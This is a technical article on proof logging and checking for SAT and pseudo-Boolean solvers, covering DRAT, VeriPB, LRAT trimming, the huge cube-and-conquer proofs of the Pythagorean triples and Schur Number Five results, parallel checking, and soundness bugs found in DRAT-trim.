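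Clauses are poorly suited to this argument. Writing a parity constraint on k variables takes 2ᵏ⁻¹ clauses, because each clause excludes only one wrong combination. Proof length is a deeper problem. *Proof Generation for CDCL Solvers Using Gauss-Jordan Elimination* (Soos and Bryant, 2023) uses a family of formulas that Urquhart devised from graphs. Each line of the graph is a variable, and each point has a parity constraint on the lines that meet there. Every line has two ends, so adding all the constraints cancels every variable. If the right-hand sides add up to an odd number, the formula is unsatisfiable, but the length of any resolution proof of this grows exponentially with the size parameter m.

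The smallest formula in the benchmark, with m = 3, has 153 variables and 408 clauses. Kissat, one of the best SAT solvers, had not solved it after 16 hours, even with proof logging turned off. CryptoMiniSat, a solver that adds Gaussian elimination to the usual search, solved it in one second and solved the formula for m = 40, which has 33,120 variables, in less than five minutes.

Counting arguments cause similar trouble. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes if each hole holds only one. A person sees this by counting, but Heule and Biere note that resolution proofs of it are exponentially long. A solver can avoid the long proof with cardinality reasoning, which treats a statement such as "at most one of these is true" as a single constraint.

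A solver can also use symmetry breaking. The pigeons are interchangeable, so the solver can assume without loss of generality that the first pigeon sits in the first hole, and skip arrangements that differ only in the pigeons' names. The formula need not imply the clause that records this decision, because the clause excludes some solutions whenever there are any. RAT allows such clauses, but it justifies them by changing one literal. A symmetry argument exchanges many variables at once, so a DRAT proof has to build the exchange from smaller steps.

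DRAT can in principle express all three techniques with proofs that grow only polynomially in length. But in 2014, Heule and Biere wrote that nobody knew how to do this efficiently or elegantly, and listed it among the field's open challenges. Gocht and Nordström still judged the practical overhead to be completely prohibitive.

Soos and Bryant found a way to log parity reasoning in DRAT without extending the format. They represent each parity constraint as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph in which each node tests one variable and branches on its value. A parity constraint on 20 variables needs 524,288 clauses when written out directly, but its BDD has only 39 nodes. The proof introduces a new variable for every node and then derives each sum of two constraints from their diagrams. CryptoMiniSat also had to keep a second matrix recording which original constraints had gone into each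 row, because its elimination procedure had not tracked this.

The result shows that DRAT's limits are in proof size and checking time, and that they can be severe. The standard checker, DRAT-trim, could not handle the large proofs with their many new variables. Soos and Bryant got acceptable checking times only by switching to FRAT, a related format in which the solver can supply hints. They preferred this to an entirely new proof system because the existing verified checkers could still do the final check.

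### What solvers switched off

Solver developers responded to these limits by turning techniques off. The clearest early record is the *Proceedings of SAT Competition 2013* (Balint, Belov and colleagues, 2013), where each team describes its entry. Armin Biere wrote that for the certified track he had to disable Gaussian elimination, cardinality reasoning and blocked clause addition in his solver Lingeling. He also disabled every simplification that relies on replacing a literal with an equivalent one, because this was hard to express in the formats of the time. GlueMiniSat's developers switched off one of their simplifications too, but they attributed this to a problem with implementing the output.

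The SAT Competition's *Winners per category* for 2013 lists the results for these versions. Without proofs, Lingeling won a track of 300 formulas, solving 77% of them. Its proof-writing version came tenth out of eleven in a certified track, solving 32% of 150 formulas. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the certified track contained only unsatisfiable formulas. But Glucose, a simpler solver, solved 67% of the formulas in the first track and won the certified track with 63%. Most of Lingeling's drop therefore probably came from the changes needed to produce proofs, although the results do not show how much each disabled technique contributed.

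The competition adopted DRAT the following year. This removed the obstacle to blocked clause addition, because RAT covers such clauses. Soos and Bryant wrote in 2023, however, that most solvers capable of parity reasoning still disabled it when a user asked for a proof, and then did no better than Kissat on formulas with many parity constraints. No recent entrant in the main track had used it. Solvers with Gaussian elimination competed instead in the No-Limits track, where they could answer "unsatisfiable" without a proof.

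The proof requirement thus gave developers a reason to work on clause learning, which needed no new proof machinery, instead of parity reasoning.

### Proofs made of linear inequalities

VeriPB, a checker and proof format, replaces clauses with pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. Each has the form a₁l₁ + a₂l₂ + … ≥ A, where the coefficients and A are whole numbers and each l is a variable x or its negation ¬x, which equals 1 − x. A clause is the special case in which all coefficients and A are 1. For instance, "x1 or not x2 or x3" becomes x1 + ¬x2 + x3 ≥ 1.

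Most lines of a VeriPB proof use a system called cutting planes, whose rules are simple arithmetic:

- **Literal axiom:** any literal is at least 0.
- **Addition and multiplication:** one may add two constraints, or multiply one by a positive whole number.
- **Division:** one may divide a constraint by a positive whole number and round all coefficients and the right-hand side up.
- **Saturation:** one may lower any coefficient larger than A to A.

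Division gives the system much of its power. Rounding up the coefficients after dividing never decreases the left-hand side and makes it a whole number, so if it must be at least 1.5, it must be at least 2.

An example with three pigeons and two holes shows how counting works with these rules. Let p1 mean that pigeon 1 is in the first hole and q1 that it is in the second, and define p2, q2, p3 and q3 in the same way for pigeons 2 and 3. The clauses for the first hole forbid any two pigeons from sharing it.

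| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| The three clauses for the first hole | ¬p1 + ¬p2 ≥ 1, ¬p1 + ¬p3 ≥ 1, ¬p2 + ¬p3 ≥ 1 |
| Add them | 2¬p1 + 2¬p2 + 2¬p3 ≥ 3 |
| Divide by 2 and round up | ¬p1 + ¬p2 + ¬p3 ≥ 2 |
| Do the same for the second hole | ¬q1 + ¬q2 + ¬q3 ≥ 2 |
| Add the clauses that give each pigeon a hole | p1 + p2 + p3 + q1 + q2 + q3 ≥ 3 |
| Add the last three results | 6 ≥ 7 |

The last step adds each variable to its negation. Each such pair sums to 1, so the left-hand side is 6 for any assignment. This contradiction completes the proof. The number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of pigeons.

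Parity is less obviously suited to inequalities, but Gocht and Nordström handle it by adding new variables. For example, the condition that an odd number of x, y and z are true can be written as x + y + z = 1 + 2t, where t is a new variable that is either 0 or 1. Adding two such equations gives every shared variable the coefficient 2, so it no longer affects whether the sum is odd or even. Gocht and Nordström built this method into MiniSat and found that logging overhead, proof size and checking time were all orders of magnitude lower than with a DRAT-based method for the same reasoning.

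Introducing t requires a rule for adding constraints that the formula does not imply. VeriPB's rule for this is redundance-based strengthening, which generalizes RAT. The solver supplies the new constraint C and a witness ω, which is a recipe for changing an assignment. The proof must show that F ∧ ¬C implies (F ∧ C)↾ω, where ↾ω means "after applying the recipe". That is, whenever an assignment satisfies F but violates C, the changed assignment satisfies both. RAT is the case in which the recipe makes one literal true, and *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB for the SAT Competition 2026* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026) shows how to write a RAT step this way.

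The witness may also swap variables, as symmetry arguments require. In the formula "a or b", for example, a and b play the same role, so a solver may want to add a + ¬b ≥ 1, which rules out the case where a is false and b is true. The witness swaps a and b. Any assignment that violates the new constraint has a = 0 and b = 1, and the swap changes these to a = 1 and b = 0, which satisfies both the formula and the constraint.

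When a formula has many overlapping symmetries, repairing one constraint with a swap can break another that the solver added earlier. *Certified Dominance and Symmetry Breaking for Combinatorial Optimisation* (Bogaerts, Gocht and colleagues, 2023) therefore added a dominance rule. The proof specifies an order on assignments, and the rule allows a new constraint if every solution that violates it can be turned into a solution strictly earlier in the order. There are finitely many assignments, so if a solution exists, there is a first one, and it must satisfy the constraint.

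VeriPB thus strictly generalizes DRAT, with a handful of arithmetic rules and two strengthening rules instead of a special rule for every technique. Anders and colleagues see little reason to use it for a solver whose reasoning DRAT already captures efficiently. It is useful for solvers that use cardinality reasoning, Gaussian elimination or symmetry breaking. The SAT Competition accepted VeriPB proofs in 2023. Solvers in that year's main track, where proofs were compulsory, included BreakID-Kissat, which adds symmetry breaking to Kissat, and MiniSat+XorEngine, which adds parity reasoning to MiniSat.

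### A learned constraint that RUP cannot verify

Some solvers use 0-1 inequalities for their own search as well as for their proofs. Such a solver learns a new inequality after each contradiction, much as a SAT solver learns a clause. VeriPB supports a version of RUP for inequalities, so one might expect these solvers to log their work by printing each constraint they learn. Koops, Le Berre and colleagues, in *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization* (2025), give a small example in which this fails. It has two constraints:

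- C1: 2x + 2y + 2z + u + v ≥ 5
- C2: 2¬x + 2¬y + 2¬z + u + v ≥ 5

Suppose the solver guesses x = 0. C1 then forces both y and z to be 1, since without either of them the left-hand side reaches at most 4. But with y = z = 1, the left-hand side of C2 is also at most 4, which is a contradiction. The solver now works out what to learn:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove u and v from C1 by assuming the best case, that both are 1 | 2x + 2y + 2z ≥ 3 |
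| Divide by 2 and round up | x + y + z ≥ 2 |
| Multiply by 2 | 2x + 2y + 2z ≥ 4 |
| Add C2 | u + v ≥ 3 |

Two variables that are 0 or 1 cannot add up to 3, so the solver has proved that C1 and C2 contradict each other. A RUP check of the constraint u + v ≥ 3 first assumes its negation, u + v ≤ 2, which is always true and adds no information. Neither C1 nor C2 alone forces any variable, because the coefficients in each add up to 8 and no single variable contributes more than 2. Propagation therefore stops at once, and the check fails even though the learned constraint is correct.

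A stronger but slower check would test whether the constraints have a solution when variables can take fractional values. This check would also miss the contradiction, because x = y = z = ½ and u = v = 1 satisfies every constraint. Deriving the contradiction requires rounding, and the checker has no efficient way to find where to round.

The solver therefore has to write down the operations themselves, and the checker repeats the arithmetic. This is less convenient than a clausal proof, but the extra work is moderate for basic search because the solver has just carried out these operations and uses the same rules as the proof system.

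A log that uses explicit arithmetic must match the solver's constraints exactly. The solver Sat4j, for example, simplifies constraints as it reads them. If it reads 6x1 + 2x2 + x3 + x4 ≥ 5 and already knows that x4 = 0, it stores 5x1 + 2x2 + x3 ≥ 5. This does not affect a RUP proof, but explicit arithmetic that starts from the original constraint gives a different result from the solver's, so the log must also justify the simplification.

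Even VeriPB lacks rules for some techniques, such as the mixed-integer rounding cuts used by RoundingSat, another solver for 0-1 inequalities. These cuts, which come from integer programming, combine and tighten inequalities. From 4x1 + 7x2 + 5x3 + 3x5 ≥ 9 and 3x1 + 2x2 + 2x4 ≥ 3, RoundingSat obtains 3x1 + 4x2 + 2x3 + 2x5 ≥ 5. It has to log this step as a proof by contradiction, which assumes that the new constraint is false and derives 2x4 ≥ 3, which is impossible, in three lines of arithmetic. Koops and colleagues write that a dedicated rule would greatly simplify the logging. That rule would also have to be implemented correctly in the checker.

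### Proving that a solution is optimal

When a solver logs a solution with objective value 6 in a VeriPB proof for a minimization problem, the checker can add the constraint that the objective value is at most 5. If the proof then reaches a contradiction, 6 is the optimum.

A solver may also work upward from a lower bound, as in an example from Koops and colleagues. The objective to minimize is x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 + 4x4 + 5x5 + 6x6. The solver first assumes that all six variables are 0, reaches a contradiction and learns 3x2 + 2x3 + x4 + x5 ≥ 4. Dividing by 3 and rounding up gives x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 ≥ 2. Each of these variables has a coefficient of at least 2 in the objective, so the objective is at least 4. The solver repeats the process to raise the bound to 6, then finds a solution with value 6.

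### What logging and checking cost

Koops and colleagues added proof logging to RoundingSat and to two versions of Sat4j, one that learns inequalities by cutting planes and one that learns clauses by resolution. They tested the solvers on the 397 decision problems and 478 optimization problems of the Pseudo-Boolean Competition 2024. They first ran each solver without logging and kept the problems it solved within an hour. They then reran it on those problems with logging, used VeriPB to translate each proof into a more explicit form, and checked the result with the verified checker CakePB.

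| | RoundingSat | Sat4j Cutting Planes | Sat4j Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 555 | 322 | 366 |
| Extra solving time for logging, median | 2.7% | 2.6% | 9.7% |
| 95% of problems below | 21.1% | 14.2% | 42% |
| Worst case | 46.2% | 51.7% | 71% |
| Checking time divided by solving time, median | 1.43 | 0.54 | 1.33 |
| 95% of problems within | 9.22 | 1.60 | 20.9 |
| Worst case | 19.17 | 3.83 | 338 |

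Writing the proof added little time in most cases. For Sat4j Cutting Planes, checking a proof typically took about half as long as finding it. RoundingSat's proofs typically took somewhat longer to check than to find, but every check that finished took at most 11,730 seconds (about 3.3 hours), well below the nine hours that the SAT Competition's nine-to-one ratio of checking time to solving time would allow.

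For 10 of the 555 problems, or just under 2%, the RoundingSat proof did not make it through the whole process. One proof was too large for the 100 GB of available disk space. On machines with 14 GB of memory, VeriPB ran out of memory on seven others and CakePB on two more. The answers to these 10 problems may well have been correct, but they remained unchecked.

The ratio for Sat4j Resolution is 338 because this version prints its learned clauses as RUP steps without hints, as a SAT solver does for DRAT. VeriPB must then search for the reason behind each clause by propagating through inequalities, which is slower than propagating through clauses, and it has no special method for proofs that consist only of clauses. On three problems, VeriPB had not finished after ten hours. Koops and colleagues suggest adding hints or building a dedicated clause checker into VeriPB, and regard this as an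 engineering problem. Until someone does this, ordinary DRAT-style proofs may still be much slower to check in a format that can express everything DRAT can.

The experiment supports the claim that logging is practical for this type of solver, which Koops and colleagues describe as a first for an optimization paradigm. It does not show whether logging remains practical for problems that take much longer than an hour, where proofs would be larger and disk and memory limits would matter more. Organizers have continued to adopt the tools. The PB26 competition (2026) uses a completely rewritten VeriPB that introduces a new version of the format and still accepts proofs in the previous one.

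### Proof logging as a debugging tool

Proof logging helps developers even if no user asks for a proof. Heule and Biere report that it was added to the solver PicoSAT mainly to make testing and debugging more efficient. Without proofs, a tester notices unsound reasoning only if the solver reports a satisfiable formula as unsatisfiable. Such cases are hard to produce because most wrong clauses do not exclude every solution. The failing inputs also tend to remain large after automatic reduction, which makes the fault harder to find. If a checker tests each clause as the solver learns it, the first one to fail leads the developer close to the bug.

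Koops and colleagues likewise found bugs in RoundingSat that extensive earlier testing had missed. Two of the bugs never caused a wrong answer, but they made the solver's reasoning weaker than intended.

One problem was in RoundingSat's rounding cuts. When a negative coefficient was already an exact multiple of the divisor, the solver rounded it up to the next multiple instead of leaving it unchanged. A larger coefficient makes an "at least A" constraint easier to satisfy, so the solver excluded fewer possibilities than it could have.

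The other concerned bounds on the cost. Once RoundingSat has a solution of cost 12, it only needs to search for solutions that cost at most 11. If four times some sum X is also known to be at most the cost, RoundingSat should derive that X is at most 11/4, which rounds down to 2. Instead it used the old value of 12 and derived only that X is at most 3.

Proof logging exposed both bugs because the arithmetic in the log produced a stronger constraint than the one the solver had stored. Comparing answers with those of other solvers would not have revealed them, since the answers were correct. A RUP check would probably have missed them too, because a constraint that is weaker than necessary is still true. Requiring the log to match the solver's constraints exactly makes logging laborious to add, but it also exposed mistakes that only slowed the solver.

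## Very large proofs and how their size was managed

One of the RoundingSat proofs went unchecked because it did not fit on a 100 GB disk. Researchers have checked proofs thousands of times that size for two problems about coloring whole numbers. They had to divide the proofs into pieces, compress them, and in one case delete them and publish instructions for rebuilding them.

### Two coloring problems

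A Pythagorean triple consists of three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether one can color every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one color. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that such a coloring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825.

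Their formula has one variable per number, true if the number is red. Each triple gives two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5 these are "x3 or x4 or x5", which rules out three blue numbers, and "not x3 or not x4 or not x5", which rules out three red ones. If a number occurs in only one triple, one can choose its color last to keep that triple from being all one color, so the triple's clauses can be removed. Repeating this simplification cut the formula for 7,825 from 6,494 variables to 3,745. Red and blue are interchangeable, so Heule and colleagues also fixed the color of 2,520, the number that occurs most often.

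The other problem goes back to Issai Schur's work in the early twentieth century. The task is to find the largest n for which the whole numbers from 1 to n can be colored with k colors so that no equation a + b = c has all its numbers in one color. With two colors the answer is 4, and the proof takes a few lines. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. The number 5 can then be neither red (1 + 4 = 5) nor blue (2 + 3 = 5).

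The Schur number for k colors is the largest n for which the whole numbers from 1 to n can be colored so that a, b and c never all share a color when a + b = c. It is 13 for three colors and 44 for four, and *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) showed that it is 160 for five. A solver can find a valid five-coloring of the numbers up to 160 in less than a minute. Proving that none exists up to 161 took more than 14 CPU years, where a CPU year is one processor core running for a year.

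### Splitting a problem into millions of pieces

Both projects used a method called cube-and-conquer. A cube is a list of literals assumed to be true, which defines one region of the search. A program first splits the formula into many cubes by choosing a variable, treating the true and false cases separately, and repeating this within each case. It chooses each variable by testing candidates as both true and false and measuring how much the formula simplifies. Once a region looks easy enough, an ordinary clause-learning solver takes over.

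How well a problem is split greatly affects how long it takes to solve. Heule and colleagues estimated that the Pythagorean problem would take 300,000 CPU hours with the default way of choosing variables to split on. After they tuned that method to the problem, solving it took 35,000.

The regions are independent, so thousands of cores can work on them without communicating. A complete proof then needs three parts:

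- a proof that the simplified formula, with its symmetries removed, is a valid replacement for the original
- for each cube, a proof that the formula has no solution in that region
- a proof that the cubes together cover every possible assignment

The third part is easy to overlook, since a missing cube would leave part of the search unexamined. Heule and colleagues give a small example with seven cubes:

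| Cube | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| A | x5 true, x3 false |
| B | x5 true, x3 true, x7 true |
| C | x5 true, x3 true, x7 false |
| D | x5 false, x2 true |
| E | x5 false, x2 false, x3 true, x6 false |
| F | x5 false, x2 false, x3 true, x6 true |
| G | x5 false, x2 false, x3 false |

When the solver rules out a cube, the proof gains a clause that forbids that combination of values. The clauses for B and C differ only in x7, so resolution combines them into "not x5 or not x3". Combining this with the clause for A, "not x5 or x3", gives "not x5". On the other side of the tree, E and F combine into "x5 or x2 or not x3". Combining this with G gives "x5 or x2", and combining the result with D gives "x5". The clauses "x5" and "not x5" contradict each other, which completes the proof in six steps. Without cube D, the derivation would stop at "x5 or x2". Covering n cubes always takes n − 1 such steps,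 so even for ten million cubes this part of the proof is short by the standards of these projects.

Nearly all the size is in the second part:

| | Pythagorean triples | Schur Number Five |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes at the top level | 1,000,000 | 10,330,615 |
| CPU hours for splitting | 21,900 | 27,600 |
| CPU hours for solving the pieces | 13,200 | 95,600 |
| Elapsed time | About 2 days | Under 3 days |
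| CPU hours for checking | 16,000 | About 316,000 (36 CPU years) |
| DRAT proof, compressed | 14 terabytes | 880 terabytes |

The Pythagorean proof takes up almost 200 terabytes uncompressed, and Heule puts the Schur proof at about ten times that in the same format. The figure usually given for the Schur proof, two petabytes (2,000 terabytes), refers instead to the compressed LRAT version with hints, which measures 2.18 petabytes.

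The checking times are not directly comparable either, because the Pythagorean figure covers only a single pass with the unverified checker DRAT-trim. For Schur Number Five, 20.5 of the 36 CPU years went into producing the LRAT version and 15.6 into checking it with a verified program. Together, these two steps took about two and a half times as long as finding the result, which Heule considers a reasonable overhead for a result of this kind.

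### What the researchers kept

For the Pythagorean triples problem, Heule and colleagues generated and checked the proofs for all million cubes, but they judged even 14 terabytes too much to share and published the cubes instead. Because the cubes form a tree, a file needs only one new literal for each, and all the cube files came to 68 GB after compression. Anyone can give these files to a solver, which rebuilds the full proof in about 13,000 CPU hours, and then check the result.

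Rebuilding the proof almost doubles the work of checking, but it spares the user from downloading and unpacking many terabytes. The user also doesn't have to trust the solver that rebuilds it. In *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016) later verified the Pythagorean proof with their own checker, which they had proved correct in the proof assistant Coq.

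The Schur proof was too large to check in one run, so Heule ran the verified checker on each cube separately. For each cube, the checker read the formula, the clause that forbids the cube, and the proof. If the proof was valid, it printed the formula and the clause as it had parsed them. A standard file-comparison tool then confirmed that the printed formula was the intended one. The procedure stored each confirmed clause, combined them into a new 1 GB formula, and checked a 3 GB proof that this formula is unsatisfiable. The only part this procedure did not check was the few lines of code that turn Schur's question into a formula.

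The remaining part of the Schur proof justifies removing the symmetry between the five colors. It is far smaller than the rest, but it still takes up 35 megabytes and adds almost a million clauses, which shows how laborious symmetry arguments are in DRAT.

### Deletion lines and binary encoding

Most users do not have a supercomputer, and even an ordinary problem can produce a log that fills the disk or exhausts memory. Several remedies address different parts of this problem.

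One is the deletion line, which the SAT Competition illustrates with the eight-clause formula from the RAT example:

| Lines in the log | Effect | Clauses in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 0 | Adds "x1 or x2" | 9 |
| d 1 2 -3 0 | Deletes "x1 or x2 or not x3" | 8 |
| 1 0 | Adds "x1" | 9 |
| d 1 2 0, d 1 3 4 0, d 1 -2 -4 0 | Deletes three clauses that contain x1 | 6 |
| 2 0 | Adds "x2" | 7 |
| 0 | Adds the empty clause | Finished |

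Every deleted clause is redundant because a shorter clause already implies it. Without the deletions, the checker would propagate through 11 clauses at the last step instead of 7.

Binary encoding makes the file smaller. In the text format, a literal such as −8193 takes five characters and a space. The binary format first turns each literal into a positive number, 2n for the variable n and 2n + 1 for its negation, so −8193 becomes 16,387. It then cuts this number into groups of seven bits and stores each group in one byte, using the eighth bit to mark whether another byte follows. Small numbers take one byte and larger ones two or three. The competition's example, a log of two lines, shrinks from 26 bytes to 12, and real proofs shrink by roughly a factor of three.

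General-purpose compression can shrink a log further. Combined with methods designed for clauses, it reduced the Pythagorean proof by a factor of about 14. But compression doesn't remove any steps, so the checker still has to go through them all.

### Backward checking and trimming

A solver logs every clause it learns, because there is no way to tell in advance which ones will matter, and many turn out to be useless. A checker can skip these by working backward. It starts with the empty clause at the end of the log, finds the contradiction by unit propagation, and marks the clauses involved. It then moves up the log line by line, testing each marked clause and marking the clauses used in that test. It skips unmarked clauses because nothing later depends on them.

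The marked clauses also form a smaller proof, which the checker can write to a new file with hints. This is called trimming, hence the name DRAT-trim. Trimming a DRAT log takes a great deal of propagation, but if the solver has written hints, a trimming program only has to follow them. *Faster LRAT Checking than Solving with CaDiCaL* (Pollitt, Fleury and Biere, 2023) presents Lrat-Trim, which trims without looking at the literals. Lrat-Trim follows the hints back from the empty clause, drops every clause it does not reach, renumbers the rest, and inserts a deletion line after the last use of each clause.

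In the three-line proof from the beginning, for example, if the solver had also learned "not a", which follows from clauses 3 and 4, but never used it, Lrat-Trim would remove that step. If the hints for the clause "c" were 7, 2, 3, Lrat-Trim would also delete clause 1 of the original formula before the first step, because no step would need it.

Pollitt and colleagues report that trimming often shrinks a proof by a factor of two to three. Some proofs of sudoku-like problems shrank to 1% of their original size, while others needed over 80% of their clauses. Working backward takes more memory because the checker has to hold the whole proof. A forward checker can discard a clause as soon as it reads the deletion line, so it needs no more memory than the solver did.

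### Trading disk space for time

Pollitt, in *Efficient Certificate Checking*, measures what hints cost and save on one problem, sudoku-N30-10, with the solver CaDiCaL and a final check by the verified checker cake_lpr:

| Route | Log size | After trimming | Solving | Trimming | Final check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proof | – | – | 4,770 s | – | – | 4,770 s |
| DRAT, trimmed | 21 GB | 13 GB | 4,801 s | 5,639 s | 812 s | 11,252 s |
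| LRAT, untrimmed | 70 GB | – | 5,100 s | – | 3,819 s | 8,919 s |
| LRAT, trimmed | 70 GB | 18 GB | 5,100 s | 263 s | 900 s | 6,263 s |

Writing the DRAT log adds only 31 seconds to the solver's running time, but DRAT-trim then takes 5,639 seconds, longer than the solver needed for the whole problem, to work out which clauses each step used. With LRAT, the solver records this information as it runs, which takes 330 seconds more than solving without a proof. Trimming the LRAT proof takes another 263 seconds but shortens the final check by 2,919 seconds. In total, the LRAT route takes 31% longer than solving alone, compared with 136% longer for the DRAT route.

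The faster route needs 70 GB of disk space, while the slower one needs 21 GB. The two trimmed proofs are similar in size and take about the same time to check, so the extra space is needed only temporarily. On a machine with 50 GB free, though, only the slower of the two routes would work.

A broader test by Pollitt and colleagues supports this single-problem result. On 127 unsatisfiable problems from the 2022 competition, the average overhead was 30% with LRAT, 125% with FRAT (where hints are optional), and 180% with DRAT. For one problem submitted by Amazon Web Services, the solver needed less than 600 seconds and wrote a FRAT log of only 400 MB, but filling in the missing hints took nearly ten hours and produced a 3.8 GB file.

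### Checking while the solver runs

A solver can also avoid storing a log on disk by sending each step to a checker that runs at the same time. The checker tests the step and keeps the new clause for as long as the solver does. This works well with LRAT because its hints make checking fast enough to keep up with the solver.

The method matters most for parallel solvers. In systems such as Mallob, hundreds of threads work on the same formula and exchange learned clauses, so a proof found by one thread may depend on steps from many others. An earlier method had each thread write its own file, then assembled the necessary steps into a single log. Schreiber (2024), in *Trusted Scalable SAT Solving with On-The-Fly LRAT Checking*, found that producing and checking this log added more than 330% to the median running time on 76 cores, and more than 750% on 1,216 cores. All the steps had to pass through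 one process, so adding cores made the bottleneck worse.

Schreiber instead gives every solver thread its own checker. The difficulty is what to do with a clause from another thread, since the receiving checker has not seen the steps behind it. Simply accepting the clause would mean trusting the whole communication system, where a single flipped bit could turn a correct clause into a false one. So the checker that first verifies a clause c also computes a signature for it:

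s(c) = H(K, id, c, s(F))

H is a function that scrambles its input into 128 bits, K is a secret key known only to the checkers, id is the clause's number, and s(F) is a signature of the original formula. The clause is sent with its signature. The receiving checker recomputes the signature and accepts the clause only if the two signatures match. If an error alters the clause in transit, the chance that they still match is about 1 in 2¹²⁸.

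The median overhead was at most 42% on up to 2,432 cores, and the checkers were idle most of the time. Users have to trust about 1,000 lines of code, compared with about 100,000 for the solver and the system that distributes it.

*Real-time Proof Checking for Distributed Incremental SAT Solving* (Schreiber, Fleury and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to incremental solving, in which a user solves a formula, adds more clauses and solves it again. The threads may then be working on different versions of the formula. Suppose one thread has read only "a or b" and "a or not b", from which it learns "a". A second thread has also read the newer clause "not a", so it may import "a" and derive a contradiction. If it sent that contradiction back, the first thread would wrongly report its two clauses as unsatisfiable. Each signature therefore includes the version of the formula that the clause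 came from, and a checker accepts clauses only from its own version or an earlier one.

The median overhead stayed below 33% on up to 1,216 cores, but it was often higher for problems from program verification that consisted of thousands of trivial questions. Checking also takes memory, because both the solver and its checker store each clause. This initially added 45% to memory use, but Schreiber and colleagues reduced the increase to 32% by storing the differences between consecutive literals in a clause. A clause with the literal numbers 5, 12, 139 and 392 becomes 5, 7, 127 and 253, which takes 5 bytes instead of 16.

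This approach gives up one of the main benefits of proof logging. No proof remains when the run ends, so a third party who doubts the answer has to repeat the whole computation. That is acceptable for a company that checks its own software every night, but hardly for a mathematical theorem.

*A Natively Parallel Proof Framework for Clause-Sharing SAT Solving* (Götz, Dörr and Schreiber, 2026) recovers the lasting proof by leaving it in separate files, one per thread. Each thread also records which clauses it imported. Afterward, one checker per file tests the steps and provisionally accepts the imported clauses. It then sends each imported clause to the checker for the file where the clause originated, which confirms that the clause is there. Each step may use only clauses with lower numbers than its own, because otherwise two threads could each justify a clause by importing it from the other.

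The drawback is again proof size. On 3,072 cores, the solver typically wrote about 5 GB of proof per second. The largest proof, for a formula with only 273 variables, reached 2 terabytes after 258 seconds of solving. But with as many checkers as solver threads, checking it took 127 seconds.

### Proofs that nobody can read

No person could read even a small fraction of these proofs, which raises the question of what they are worth to mathematics. Heule and colleagues concede that, from a human point of view, such a proof is "a giant heap of random information". They contrast it with the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, in which mathematicians constructed the core of the argument and a computer confirmed the details.

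The proof settled a question that had been open for decades. Before 2016, nobody knew whether the numbers from 1 to n could be colored red and blue for every n without a Pythagorean triple of a single color, and the best known coloring reached 7,664. The computation also gave a partial explanation. Once the color of 2,520 is chosen, the colors of 2,304 other numbers are the same in every valid coloring up to 7,824. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 always have one color, while 625 and 7,800 have the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825², the number 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. This last step is easy to follow and resembles the end of the two-color Schur proof, but the reason those four numbers must have those colors is still hidden in the computation.

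Shorter proofs would take less space to store and less time to check, and might be easier to learn from. In the report on the 2025 seminar that Heule co-organized, Bjørner and colleagues say that practical proof logging requires solvers that can produce concise proofs, and they describe the conflict between short proofs and simple checkers as one of the seminar's key topics. Brevity alone doesn't make a proof understandable, however. Trimming only removes unnecessary steps, while the counting proof for pigeons and holes is short and clear because it shows why the contradiction arises.

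No one knows whether the Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem has a proof that people can read. Heule and colleagues conjecture that for any number of colors, there is some n for which every coloring of the numbers 1 to n contains a Pythagorean triple in a single color. They consider it possible that this is true but that each case has only a gigantic proof like theirs, and that the proofs grow so fast that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove the general statement.

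## Bugs in the proof checkers and the move to verified checkers

Confidence in proofs of this size depends on the checker, which for DRAT has usually been DRAT-trim. A basic RUP checker needs little more than 100 lines of code, but *Two Flavors of DRAT* (Rebola-Pardo and Biere, 2019) counts 1,600 lines of C in DRAT-trim. Much of the extra code is there for speed, including the intricate data structures that SAT solvers use for unit propagation. DRAT-trim can also trim proofs and output a trimmed formula and a graph of the dependencies between clauses, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *DRAT-trim* page. It is still far simpler than a solver, but it is long enough to contain mistakes.

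### Faults in DRAT-trim

Peter Lammich, then at the Technical University of Munich, found some of these mistakes while building a DRAT checker and proving it correct in the proof assistant Isabelle. The proof required him to state exactly every condition that a valid step must meet. While doing this, he noticed that DRAT-trim left out a check needed for soundness. A maliciously constructed proof file could make it certify a satisfiable formula as unsatisfiable. DRAT-trim's developers confirmed the bug and fixed it. Lammich reports in *The GRAT Tool Chain* that several bugs were known by 2017, most of them already fixed.

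Lammich's account does not name the missing check, but an example using the RAT rule shows how a single omission could make a checker accept a false proof. Take a formula whose only clause is "a", which is satisfiable. A false proof might begin by adding "not a" with "not a" as the pivot. Under the RAT rule, the checker must examine every clause that contains "a". Assuming that a is true leads to no contradiction with the only such clause, so a correct checker rejects the line. A checker that overlooked the clause would have nothing left to test and would accept "not a". The formula would then contain both "a" and "not a", and the empty clause would follow. The actual bug may have been in another part of the program.

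Lammich also found numeric and buffer overflows in the code that reads the input. A numeric overflow occurs when a number is too large for the space reserved for it. For example, a program that keeps only the last 32 bits of each number reads 4,294,967,297 (2³² + 1) as 1. The clauses "x1" and "not x4294967297" can both be true because they concern different variables. After the overflow they become "x1" and "not x1", which contradict each other. Even if every later step of the check were correct, the verdict would be wrong because it would concern a different formula.

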